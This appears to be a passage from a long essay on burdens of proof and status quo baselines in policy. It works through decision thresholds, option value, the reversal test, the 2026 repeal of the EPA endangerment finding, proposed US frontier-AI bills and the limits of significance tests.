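Aijaz and colleagues think that once a decision depends on the answer, even the duty to possess evidence can be uneven, and that this happens exactly when the costs and benefits of the two options are lopsided. If someone late for an appointment comes to a fork in the road, a wrong turn is equally bad either way, so they should go whichever way the evidence points, however slightly. Climbing a doubtful ladder to clean a gutter is different, because the harm from a fall far outweighs the benefit of a clean gutter. They also apply the point to marriage, and advise anyone who isn't sure about it not to go ahead.

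If that is right, burdens of proof in practical matters have no independent source. They depend on how bad each mistake would be, which is the central claim of the weighing view.

### Changing a belief and reaching a decision

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford reached a similar conclusion from the study of argument in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* (2007). They point out that a court has to reach a practical decision, whereas people in a discussion often just want to make a claim seem more or less likely. A court therefore needs a threshold, such as reasonable doubt, but a discussion may not, because an argument can usefully raise someone's confidence from 30 to 50 percent without proving anything. Aijaz and colleagues quote Hahn and Oaksford as saying there is little point in speaking of a burden unless there is some degree of conviction "above which an action should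 be adopted".

Without a threshold, the claim that "nobody has shown it to be harmful" is evidence like any other. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much weight such claims deserve. The weight depends mostly on how good the search for harm was.

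Suppose the government's advisers start with a 30 percent probability that the new pesticide seriously damages rivers. They commission a study that would detect the damage 60 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The study finds nothing. The chance that the damage exists and the study missed it was 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the chance that there is no damage and the study found none was 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. So the probability of damage is now 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.63), or 16 percent. If the study could detect damage 95 percent of the time, with the same false alarm rate, the probability would have fallen to about 2 percent. If the weaker study had found damage, the probability would have risen to 72 percent.

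The same method explains why a finding of harm is usually stronger evidence than a failure to find it. Many tests raise few false alarms but miss a fair number of real effects. If the advisers had started from even odds, a finding of damage in the weaker study would have made them 86 percent sure of damage, while a clean result would have made them only 69 percent sure of safety. This difference comes from the study's error rates, though people might easily mistake it for a burden of proof.

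Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.6, and those from an unreliable one 3.2. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.5, slightly more than the 4.3 for arguments from negative evidence. These ratings are some evidence of how people judge arguments, but a small gap on a rating scale is weak support for any particular formula.

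In their most useful example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is weak evidence that Smith will come if nobody has replied yet, but strong evidence if everybody has. Similarly, an absence of reported fish kills is good evidence that a pesticide isn't killing fish if farmers must report every kill and all file their reports, but it is almost no evidence if no reporting system exists.

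*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends a larger role for burdens outside the courts, using an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. One person wants an investor to put money into a property, and another opposes it. The investor will do so only if convinced that it will pay, so the first person loses if doubt remains, and the opponent might win without saying a word.

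This burden is real even though there is no judge, but it is a weak objection to Hahn and Oaksford because the investor is making a decision. The burden exists because the investor will keep the money if unconvinced. The paper also concedes that when people deliberate about what to do, nobody has a burden at the start, because nobody has made a proposal yet. No side has to go first when a minister asks how farmers should control pests, but one does when the minister asks whether to license a particular pesticide.

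### The decision threshold

Suppose that a government's action brings a gain B if acting is the right choice and a loss C if it is the wrong one, both measured against not acting. Let p be the probability that acting is right. How large must p be before the government should act?

1. The expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C.
2. Not acting has a value of zero, so acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C.
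3. Rearranging this gives p > C/(B + C).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the gain and the loss are both 100, the threshold is 100/200, or 50 percent. If the gain is 100 and the loss is 900, it is 900/1000, or 90 percent. A loss much larger than the gain is therefore enough to justify a high standard of proof, without any presumption.

| Decision | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Threshold |
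|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the left road at a fork | 100 | 100 | 50 percent |
| Licensing a pesticide that might do severe damage | 100 | 900 | 90 percent |
| Climbing a borrowed ladder to clean a gutter | 1 | 100 | 99 percent |
| Climbing the same ladder to save a child from a fire | 300 | 100 | 25 percent |

The two ladder rows use invented values, but they show why a general rule about safety is hard to state. The ladder and the evidence about it are the same in both rows, yet someone who wants to clean a gutter should be nearly certain that it will hold, while someone trying to reach the child should climb even if it will probably break. The payoffs also set the 70 percent threshold for a reform under Brennan and Hamlin's curved values, because the reform would gain 24 or lose 56, and 56/(24 + 56) is 0.7.

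In the pesticide case, the advisers began with a 70 percent probability of no serious damage. At that probability, licensing is the better choice if the loss is less than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the gain. If the maker and the critics accepted the advisers' estimate, they could stop arguing about who must prove what. They could argue instead about whether lasting damage to the rivers would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as the farmworkers' illness, which is hard to judge but decides the choice.

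Requiring a maker to show at least a 90 percent probability that a product is safe gives the same result as requiring its critics to show at least a 10 percent probability that it causes damage, except when the probabilities fall exactly on those thresholds.

The formula compares acting with only one alternative, but a third option, such as protective equipment for the older pesticide, may be better than both. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together, which is Hansson's complaint about standard risk analysis. Someone who shares that complaint can give more weight to losses that people never agreed to bear, which raises C. But a person who believes that nobody may impose such a loss at all will think that no increase in C captures the objection.

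### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Stewart argues that uncertainty alone is no reason for precaution and that strong versions of the precautionary principle would make society worse off. But Stewart also thinks regulators should count people's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information before they allow a risky activity. A government can often wait and learn more, and the value of doing so can be large enough to change its decision.

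Suppose the government is a little less confident in the new pesticide and gives it a 60 percent chance of being harmless. Licensing it would gain 100 if it is harmless and lose 100 if it isn't. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so if the government had to decide now, it would grant the licence. Now suppose that a three-year study would show whether the pesticide is harmless, and that the delay would cut the gain from 100 to 90. If the government waits, it will license the pesticide only if it is harmless, so the expected value is 0.6 × 90 = 54.

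Waiting is better here because the government can license if the news is good and avoid the loss if it is bad. But if farmworkers suffer so much in the meantime that the delay cuts the gain to 25, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 25 = 15, and the government should license now. The break-even point is a remaining gain of about 33, so in this example the delay can destroy up to about two-thirds of the benefit before waiting becomes a mistake.

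| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| License now, with no way back | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, small cost of delay | 0.6 × 90 | 54 |
| Wait, learn the truth, large cost of delay | 0.6 × 25 | 15 |
| Wait, small cost of delay, but learn nothing | 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 | 14 |
| Wait for a study that is right 80 percent of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 | 35.2 |
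| License now, and withdraw in time if it proves harmful | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 | 56 |

The last three rows show that waiting has this extra value only when the act is hard to undo and the delay brings knowledge. If the government learns nothing while it waits, it faces the same gamble later for a smaller gain. An imperfect study can be worth waiting for, but with these numbers it must be right at least 64 percent of the time. If the government could withdraw the product after losing only 10, it should license the product at once, because using it would reveal the truth.

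Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in some important cases, reduce the net benefit of an activity and so justify restricting it. Claude Henry made a parallel argument the same year. Dasgupta (2017) illustrates the argument in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* with a simple example of a government that can open a forest to mining this year or next.

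Mining now brings a benefit b this year. Next year the government will learn how valuable the forest is. With probability q, mining will turn out to lose L, and otherwise it will gain G. Ignoring interest, the two choices compare as follows.

- If the government mines now and can't undo it, it expects b − qL + (1 − q)G.
- If it waits, it mines next year only when that brings a gain, so it expects (1 − q)G.

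Mining now is therefore better only if b is greater than qL. If mining were reversible, any b above zero would justify it. The difference between these thresholds, qL, is the option value of leaving the forest alone. G doesn't affect the choice because the government can have that gain either way. Suppose b is 10, q is 0.3, L is 40 and G is 30. Mining now is worth 10 − 12 + 21 = 19, which is better than never mining, but waiting is worth 21. The result doesn't depend on the government disliking risk.

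This gives defenders of the status quo part of what they wanted. It is a reason to be slower about irreversible changes, and it doesn't rely on hidden wisdom or attachment to the way things are. It also overlaps with much of the precautionary principle. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, connect the two ideas and look for the conditions under which ordinary economic reasoning would justify precaution. On their approach, precaution needs its own justification in each kind of case.

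The result is less general than it first looked. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise linearly. Many choices are about how much to do, such as how many districts to spray. In those cases, people who expect to know more in ten years can reasonably be a little less cautious now, because they will be better at limiting the damage later.

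Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that whether expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention depends on people's attitudes to risk. In their model, for progress to justify earlier prevention, what economists call prudence, roughly the urge to set more aside when the future is uncertain, must be more than twice as strong as aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that real exceptions to the effect are rare. One of those colleagues, Fisher, helped to discover the effect. Their defence also relies partly on a new definition of flexibility, so some of the disagreement is about words. The original result still holds for a licence that a government either grants or refuses.

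Restrictions can be irreversible too. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, permanent environmental damage is a reason for stricter policy, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are reasons for laxer policy, and the second effect is often larger. If every farm had to buy costly protective equipment and the new pesticide turned out to be harmless, the farms would not get their money back. But some farmworkers who fall ill during a three-year study may never recover. Option value therefore favours the choice that preserves more future options, which isn't always to leave policy unchanged.

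### What a burden adds to the arithmetic

Even if the arithmetic settles when to act, a burden of proof does more than break ties, because the formula doesn't determine who should find the numbers. In the pesticide example, the study raises the expected value from 20 to 54, so it is worth up to 34 to society as a whole. The maker may still have an incentive to remain strategically ignorant and not pay for the study, and a burden of proof removes that incentive.

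A burden of proof also saves the government from repeating the calculation for every product. Suppose a thorough examination of a product costs 5, a harmless product brings a gain of 10, and a harmful one brings a loss of 100. Officials face two groups of 100 products.

| | 20 in 100 are harmful | 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| License everything | 800 − 2,000 = −1,200 | 990 − 100 = 890 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
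| Examine everything, license the harmless ones | 800 − 500 = 300 | 990 − 500 = 490 |

When many products in a group are harmful, the best policy is to refuse each one until it passes an examination, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the maker. When few are harmful, the best policy is to allow each one unless somebody gives a reason to stop it. Both rules come from weighing costs and benefits, so a defender of this approach can accept strong burdens in particular fields, such as new drugs, and still deny that innovators or regulators bear one everywhere.

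Rules fixed in advance are also harder to bend, whereas an official can always find a reason to raise or lower the estimate of C to suit their opinion of a product. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that when Gaskins complained that skilful advocates use burdens of proof as a shadowy device, the legal scholar Ronald Allen answered that courts state their standards beforehand and that both parties know them. Public disputes seldom have that protection, so Gaskins's complaint is more convincing there.

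### When nobody knows the numbers

The most common objection to the weighing view is that people rarely know the probabilities. The philosopher Douglas Walton, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, links burdens of proof to situations where someone must decide before even "probable knowledge" is available. The critics' small field study, for example, gives little reason to set the probability at 30 percent rather than 10 or 50. A precise calculation based on a guess can also make the guess look more reliable than it is.

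The objection matters less when the whole range of estimates falls on one side of the threshold. Suppose the advisers will say only that the chance of the pesticide being harmless is between 40 and 80 percent. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the threshold is 90 percent, above the whole range, and the government should refuse without needing a better estimate. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which falls inside the range, so the government cannot decide by this calculation alone.

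Values raise the same difficulty. People disagree about how many sick farmworkers are as bad as one ruined river, and no study will settle it. If the gain is 100 and reasonable people put the loss anywhere from 50 to 900, the threshold lies between 33 and 90 percent. Even if the government knew that the chance of safety was exactly 70 percent, it could still not know whether that was high enough.

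In such cases an institution needs a default, because the farmers will spray something next season whatever the experts decide. Gardiner's worst-case rule is one candidate when its four conditions hold. A refusal until the maker supplies a study is another, and so is a small trial under monitoring. (The conventional cut-offs for statistical significance can't do this job by themselves, since researchers don't derive them from the costs of a particular decision.)

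Some defenders of weighing reply that every default implies a judgment about probability. A government that refuses the licence is acting as if the chance of safety were below the threshold, whether or not it says so. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show what the chance is. The better reply is that people can still compare defaults roughly by asking which mistake would be harder to undo, how quickly the evidence is likely to improve, and who would suffer in the meantime. For the pesticide, a trial in a few districts does reasonably well on all three, provided that the chemical can't spread to other districts through a shared river.

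## What counts as the status quo

A government needs a baseline whether it defaults to the option that changes least or weighs costs and benefits, because both approaches measure change from a starting point. "The status quo" can mean at least three things: the existing rule (what the law allows), the existing practice (what people do) or the existing state of the world (what the air, the rivers and people's bodies are like). In most disputes all three give the same baseline, so nobody needs to choose. They give different baselines when the law changes faster than behaviour, or when an unchanging practice slowly changes the world.

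Greenhouse gas emissions are the clearest case in which the status quo can mean either a current practice or the current state of the environment. People release roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a little under half of it stays in the air, raising the concentration by two or three parts per million annually. Keeping the concentration steady would require cutting emissions by nearly half immediately, and by more later as the oceans and forests absorbed less. American law on vehicle emissions defines the status quo differently, and that definition was reversed in 2026.

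| What stays the same | What that means for greenhouse gases | Who is proposing a change |
|---|---|---|
| The existing rule | Limits on new US vehicles until April 2026, none since | Until April 2026, whoever wanted to repeal the limits; since then, whoever wants them back |
| The existing practice | People go on burning fuel at about today's rate | Whoever wants to cut emissions |
| The existing state of the world | The concentration stays at about today's level | Whoever wants to go on emitting at today's rate |

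Even when the status quo means the state of the world, it has to be tied to a date. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency's head in 2009 sometimes described the pollution at issue as the amount by which concentrations exceeded pre-industrial levels. Measured against that baseline, today's atmosphere has already changed, so leaving it alone doesn't preserve the status quo.

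In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Nebel notes that what counts as the status quo can depend on the criterion used. When Coca-Cola replaced its formula in 1985, drinkers who cared about the taste lost something that drinkers who cared about the brand might have kept. Nebel doesn't think this makes the idea of a status quo useless. Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate someone's risk of a heart attack and must decide which group to compare them with.

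The choice of baseline should depend on what the presumption is meant to protect. Burke's argument about tested customs supports using existing practice as the baseline. Option value supports using the state of whatever could not be restored, which for the climate is mostly the atmosphere. But the two sides of a policy dispute disagree about how much each of these is worth, so an argument over the baseline often repeats the original dispute.

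### The reversal test

People who agree on the baseline may still prefer it only because it is there. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call such a preference status quo bias when it is inappropriate. One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent wanted to keep it and 5.7 percent chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had that less reliable service, 58.3 percent wanted to keep it and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. Adaptation could explain some of this, since a business with frequent power cuts may already own a generator, but it is hard to believe that adaptation explains all of it.

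Bostrom and Ord proposed a test to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Their example is a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many critics think its consequences would be bad, for instance because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons.

1. Someone judges that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would make things worse overall.
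2. Ask whether lowering it would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, they are committed to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than any level near it.
4. Only a few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. The critic therefore owes a reason for thinking that it is.
5. If the critic has no such reason, we should suspect status quo bias.

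The burden falls only on people who oppose change in both directions. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children, but he seems to think they already have more control than they should, so his view may pass the test. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer lives, said it wouldn't want shorter ones either, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord say the council needed to justify its position.

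The test is also useful for ordinary regulation. Suppose the law lets farmers use 2 kilograms of the older pesticide per hectare, and an official thinks that both 1.5 and 2.5 would be worse. If the ministry set the limit after trials at several doses, the official has a good reason to think so. The official needs a different reason if somebody chose 2 kilograms thirty years ago because it was a round number.

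Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to justify the status quo. One is to argue that evolution has already optimized a trait. It has probably set the ratio of heart size to body size at about the right level, but it adapted human minds to an environment very different from ours. Another is to argue that the transition costs of a change outweigh its benefits. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American measures, yet it is unclear whether the United States should switch. Bostrom and Ord respond that the transition costs of higher intelligence, such as new school curricula, would arise once, while the benefits would last.

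Risk is a harder objection than they allow. They say uncertainty favours staying put only if the expected losses from moving exceed the expected gains. That is correct, but the losses can easily exceed the gains when nobody knows which direction is better. Suppose the value of a level is 100 minus the square of its distance from the best level. The present level is 5, and the best is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Staying at 5 is then worth 96, while moving to either 3 or 7 has an expected value of 92.

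| Level | Value if 3 is best | Value if 7 is best | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 91 | 95 |
| 5 (present) | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 6 | 91 | 99 | 95 |

The present level is certainly not the best one, but moving either way makes things worse on average. Bostrom and Ord could answer that it would be another coincidence if the present level lay exactly in the middle of our uncertainty. Suppose the odds are instead 60 to 40 in favour of 7. The best choice is then to move to 5.4, but this raises the average value only from 96 to 96.16, and almost any transition cost would outweigh that gain. A modest transition cost and real uncertainty about the direction can together justify staying put, even though neither would be a strong reason alone.

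This helps critics of raising intelligence much less, because few of them are unsure about the direction. They would firmly oppose making people less intelligent.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test, which they consider especially useful against the argument from transition costs.

1. A chemical gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. It seems clear that people should use it.
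2. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. The brain damage will heal but the therapy will go on working, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Should they poison the water themselves to stay as they are?
3. Almost everyone would say no.
4. But the result is then the same as if people had used the therapy with no poison in the water. So there is a strong initial case for using it in the first place.

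The status quo has two meanings in the test. It can be the present level of intelligence, which people preserve in step 1 by intervening, or whatever happens without intervention, which they preserve in step 2 by doing nothing. According to Bostrom and Ord, the answer in step 3 already reflects transition costs and risks, because people would have to adjust to higher intelligence in that case too.

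The problem with step 3 is that people may refuse to poison the water because they dislike poisoning anyone or prefer to leave things alone, not because they think higher intelligence is better. Bostrom and Ord accept that acting and allowing may differ morally, but they set this aside because they are asking only about consequences. A fairer version would replace the poison with a switch that harmlessly returned everyone to the old level. I suspect most people would still leave the switch alone, but this version, unlike the original, tests their view of intelligence.

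The double reversal test doesn't always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Bostrom and Ord say we might take growth hormone to prevent a natural decline in height, then stop once the cause of the decline was gone.

The climate is more like height than intelligence, because coastal cities and farms suit roughly the present temperature. If a natural cooling of one degree began, people might well offset it by releasing extra greenhouse gases, but they would want to remove those gases once the cooling ended. Someone who opposes both warming and cooling can therefore meet the burden of proof, but it is harder to justify opposing both higher and lower emissions. The cost of replacing furnaces and cars is a reason to cut slowly, but it doesn't show that today's rate of emission is the right one.

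### Attachment to what exists

Nebel accepts that transition costs, uncertainty and the effort of deciding can all justify a preference for the status quo. He asks whether anything else can. In one of his examples, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, changing the road signs and every driver's memories to match. Many would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left merely because people drive there now.

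However, Nebel adopts Cohen's view that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something better. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, but Job still has reason to wish that his first children had lived. Similarly, someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence might say that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel considers this only a partial defense, since the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger. He also notes that the status quo sometimes preserves injustice, which nobody has this kind of reason to protect.

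The argument from attachment is strongest against large changes, because a slight rise in average intelligence would hardly destroy a culture. The reversal test is strongest for small changes. Bostrom and Ord concede that it is less conclusive for large ones, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. So the two arguments conflict less than they seem to.

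### When a government changes course

American courts often have to choose a baseline because federal agencies change their policies after elections. A court can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means it lacks adequate reasons. According to EPA's summary of the case law, an agency may generally reverse an earlier decision if it acknowledges the change, explains it reasonably and considers legitimate reliance interests, which are the stakes of people who made plans or spent money because of the old policy.

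The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The highway safety agency repealed it before carmakers had to comply. Carmakers expected to install mostly automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that many people would leave them attached. The US Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It also held that the agency could not justify the repeal by citing "substantial uncertainty" without explaining the evidence.

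The carmakers argued that courts should judge the repeal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to make one. The Court disagreed and said that any presumption was against changes in current policy that the record did not justify. It therefore treated the existing rule as the baseline, although no carmaker had yet had to follow it and most cars on the road had no airbags.

*FCC v. Fox* (2009) limited what an agency must show when it changes a policy. The FCC had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld its explanation. An agency must know that it is changing its policy, have good reasons for the new one and believe it is better, but it doesn't have to convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old. It must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or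 if people have seriously relied on the old one.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how an agency can fail even this test. The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation people who came to the country illegally as children. The Court found the decision arbitrary because the department had not considered how far people relied on the programme, or whether to keep the protection from deportation without the other benefits. The memorandum creating the programme stated that it gave no substantive rights, but the Court still expected the department to consider reliance.

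In trial terms, an agency that changes course has the burden of producing reasons, and its challengers have the burden of persuading the court that those reasons are inadequate. This is close to Whately's thin presumption, except that reliance on the existing policy can strengthen it. It applies equally to tightening and loosening a rule, so it protects whichever policy is in force.

Congress can choose a stronger baseline. The Clean Air Act restricts EPA's power to relax certain vehicle standards. In *NRDC v. Regan* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not let EPA withdraw a decision to regulate a contaminant. EPA argues that neither restriction covers greenhouse gases from vehicles.

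### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Clean Air Act requires it to set standards for new vehicles whose emissions contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This standard of proof is fairly low, since officials need only reasonably anticipate a danger. The 2009 endangerment finding became the basis for all federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

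On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles, including those for models already built. It left the rules on other pollutants in place. According to Foley's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, fuel economy standards, which another agency administers, also remain. EPA says the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

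EPA argued on legal grounds that the Act, on its best reading, covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Separately, it argued that regulation would be futile because, by its own modelling, eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from every vehicle in the country would change global temperature and sea level by less than the standard margin of error for measuring them.

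EPA did not adopt a new view of the science. Its July 2025 proposal had included climate science as an alternative ground, but the final rule dropped it, while noting that the agency's head still had concerns about the 2009 analysis. The omission matters for the burden of proof because a new finding that greenhouse gases were harmless would have contradicted the old one, and under *Fox* EPA would have had to give a more detailed explanation. Some commenters objected that the Act is precautionary, so a lack of confidence in the old finding couldn't justify rescinding it. EPA replied only that it was not relying on the science.

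If the agency is right about the law, no one has to prove anything about the climate. Judges decide which reading of a statute is better, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

The futility ground depends on facts, but the two sides disagree mainly about what follows from them. In its 2009 finding, EPA put the relevant vehicles' share of annual global greenhouse gas emissions at 4.3 percent. It argued then that every contributor had to do its part, because otherwise no country or industry would ever be responsible, but it now treats the small effect as a sign that Congress never meant the provision for a global problem. Each of 1,000 farmers whose runoff ruins a river could reason similarly, since no single farmer's restraint would save it. A defender of the repeal can answer that one government can regulate all the farms,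 but EPA can't regulate the rest of the world.

EPA also disputes what the status quo was. It calls the 2009 finding "unprecedented" and describes the repeal as a return to earlier principles. There is some basis for this, because before 2009 the agency had used the provision only for local and regional pollution. But its earlier policy on greenhouse gases was also in dispute. Environmental organisations petitioned EPA to regulate the gases in 1999, and it refused in 2003. The Supreme Court overturned the refusal in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), holding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that the agency had to decide whether they met the test for regulation or explain why the science was too uncertain. In 2010 and 2022, EPA rejected petitions to reconsider the finding. Under *State Farm*, the finding was the existing policy in 2026, whatever came before it, and EPA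 acknowledged that it was changing its position.

The agency adds that the 2024 presidential election was sufficient reason to revisit the question. That seems a fair explanation of why it reopened the matter, but the election can't be evidence of what Congress meant decades earlier, and the agency itself says that the statute controls regardless of policy preferences.

How much weight reliance should carry is less settled. EPA argues that no amount of reliance can justify keeping a programme that Congress never authorised, and that it therefore had no discretion to phase out the limits. It concedes that the Supreme Court has not resolved whether illegality alone is enough to explain a reversal. In *Regents*, the Court did not decide whether the programme at issue was lawful.

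*GHG Standards Repeal* (Johansson, 2026) reports that a coalition of 17 groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18. The dispute has since been mostly about procedure. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal, reports that an April order set deadlines for motions but none for the main briefs. One of the motions asked the court to suspend the repeal. On July 29, many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, arguing that EPA had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule and used methods it had not disclosed. If they are right, the public never had a chance to answer the evidence the agency relied on. On September 17, EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, and that repeal is in court too. Johansson reports no final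 decision in either case as of December 8, 2026.

The repeal took effect on April 20, so vehicles have no federal greenhouse gas limits while the judges deliberate. Menton suspects the court is going slowly so that a new administration could reverse the policy in 2029, and thinks the challengers' motions are probably meant to delay the case by a few months. Delay also hurts the challengers, because the limits stay off in the meantime.

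The new baseline has also begun to attract defenders, and within about ten weeks the old limits had become the disruptive change. Guillén (2026), in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, reports that in June carmakers urged the court not to bring the limits back, warning that reinstating them would force "drastic actions" such as restricting sales of petrol cars.

### Building stronger AI or halting it

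The baselines diverge in much the same way for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a new model, and developers keep training and releasing stronger ones. A halt would be a large change from current law and practice, while the next model would be a large change from the current state of the world, since it may have abilities that no earlier system had, so each side can truthfully call the other's proposal unprecedented.

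The state of the world is harder to hold constant with AI than with the atmosphere. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, people would still find new uses for the existing ones, so a halt would freeze the models but not their effects on jobs or security.

The reversal test applies best to the pace of AI progress. Someone who thinks both faster and slower progress would be worse has to explain why the present pace is right, even though it results from chip supplies, investment and competition, and nobody chose it as the best one. They might say that slowing down would give the lead to a rival country while speeding up would leave no time for safety work, which is a proper answer that others can examine. The test puts no burden on people who want to halt or accelerate progress, because each group favours one direction. It also works best for small changes, so it is weak on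 a sudden jump to systems far beyond human ability.

In late 2026, American lawmakers were considering several ways to allocate the burden. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which was law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer must do first. The AI company Anthropic has also drafted a bill that would require a government agency to convince a judge.

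| Proposal | Who must persuade whom | If the evidence persuades nobody |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer must get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model | The model stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator must conclude that a model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards to apply | The model stays available |
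| Anthropic's draft bill | The agency must convince a judge | The agency loses |

The MONITOR Act is close to the risk-creator rule, and Anthropic's draft is closer to the presumption of liberty. But as with the pesticide, the standard of proof could reverse their effects.

An agency that has to convince a judge also needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. The third proposal in Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which should give the agency more of that evidence. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to other people.

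Timing may matter more than any of this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if the company later loses in court. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and no court can recall them all. For those models, putting the burden of proof on the government does little unless a judge can act before release. Requiring approval in advance avoids this problem but delays everyone's access to useful models. If a review took longer than developing the next model, it would in practice set the pace of the whole field.

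## Whether scientific standards of evidence already favour one side

When researchers test whether a chemical makes people ill, they usually start from the null hypothesis, the default assumption that it has no effect, and reject it only when the data would be surprising if the chemical had no effect. A government that waits for scientists to establish harm before acting therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say the chemical is harmful, even if its own law places that burden elsewhere.

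### What a significance test can miss

Suppose researchers compare people living beside fields sprayed with the new pesticide to similar people living elsewhere. The conventional test has three steps.

1. They assume that the pesticide makes no difference.
2. They work out how often chance alone would then produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one they found.
3. If the answer is less than 5 percent of the time, they call the gap statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise they do not reject it.

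The 5 percent convention limits false positives. If the pesticide is harmless, only about one such study in 20 will find a significant gap. The convention does not limit false negatives, which depend on the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size.

Suppose the pesticide doubles the rate of an illness from 1 percent to 2 percent. With 200 people in each group, the expected number of cases is two among the unexposed and four among the exposed. Chance often produces a gap that small, so the study has only about a 13 percent chance of detecting the doubling. If a million people live beside sprayed fields, the pesticide would still make an additional 10,000 of them ill.

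| People in each group | Expected cases (unexposed, exposed) | Chance of detecting the doubling | Probability of a doubling after a study that finds nothing significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 and 4 | 13 percent | 48 percent |
| 2,000 | 20 and 40 | 74 percent | 21 percent |
| 4,000 | 40 and 80 | 96 percent | 4 percent |

The last column assumes that the researchers began with even odds between a doubling and no effect. The small study barely changes those odds, so its negative result is very weak evidence about the pesticide's effect. A confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, would make this clear. If the small study found two cases in the unexposed group and four in the exposed group, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 1.4 percentage points fewer cases to 3.4 points more. "No significant effect" would be a correct description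 of that result, but the data would also be compatible with a quadrupling.

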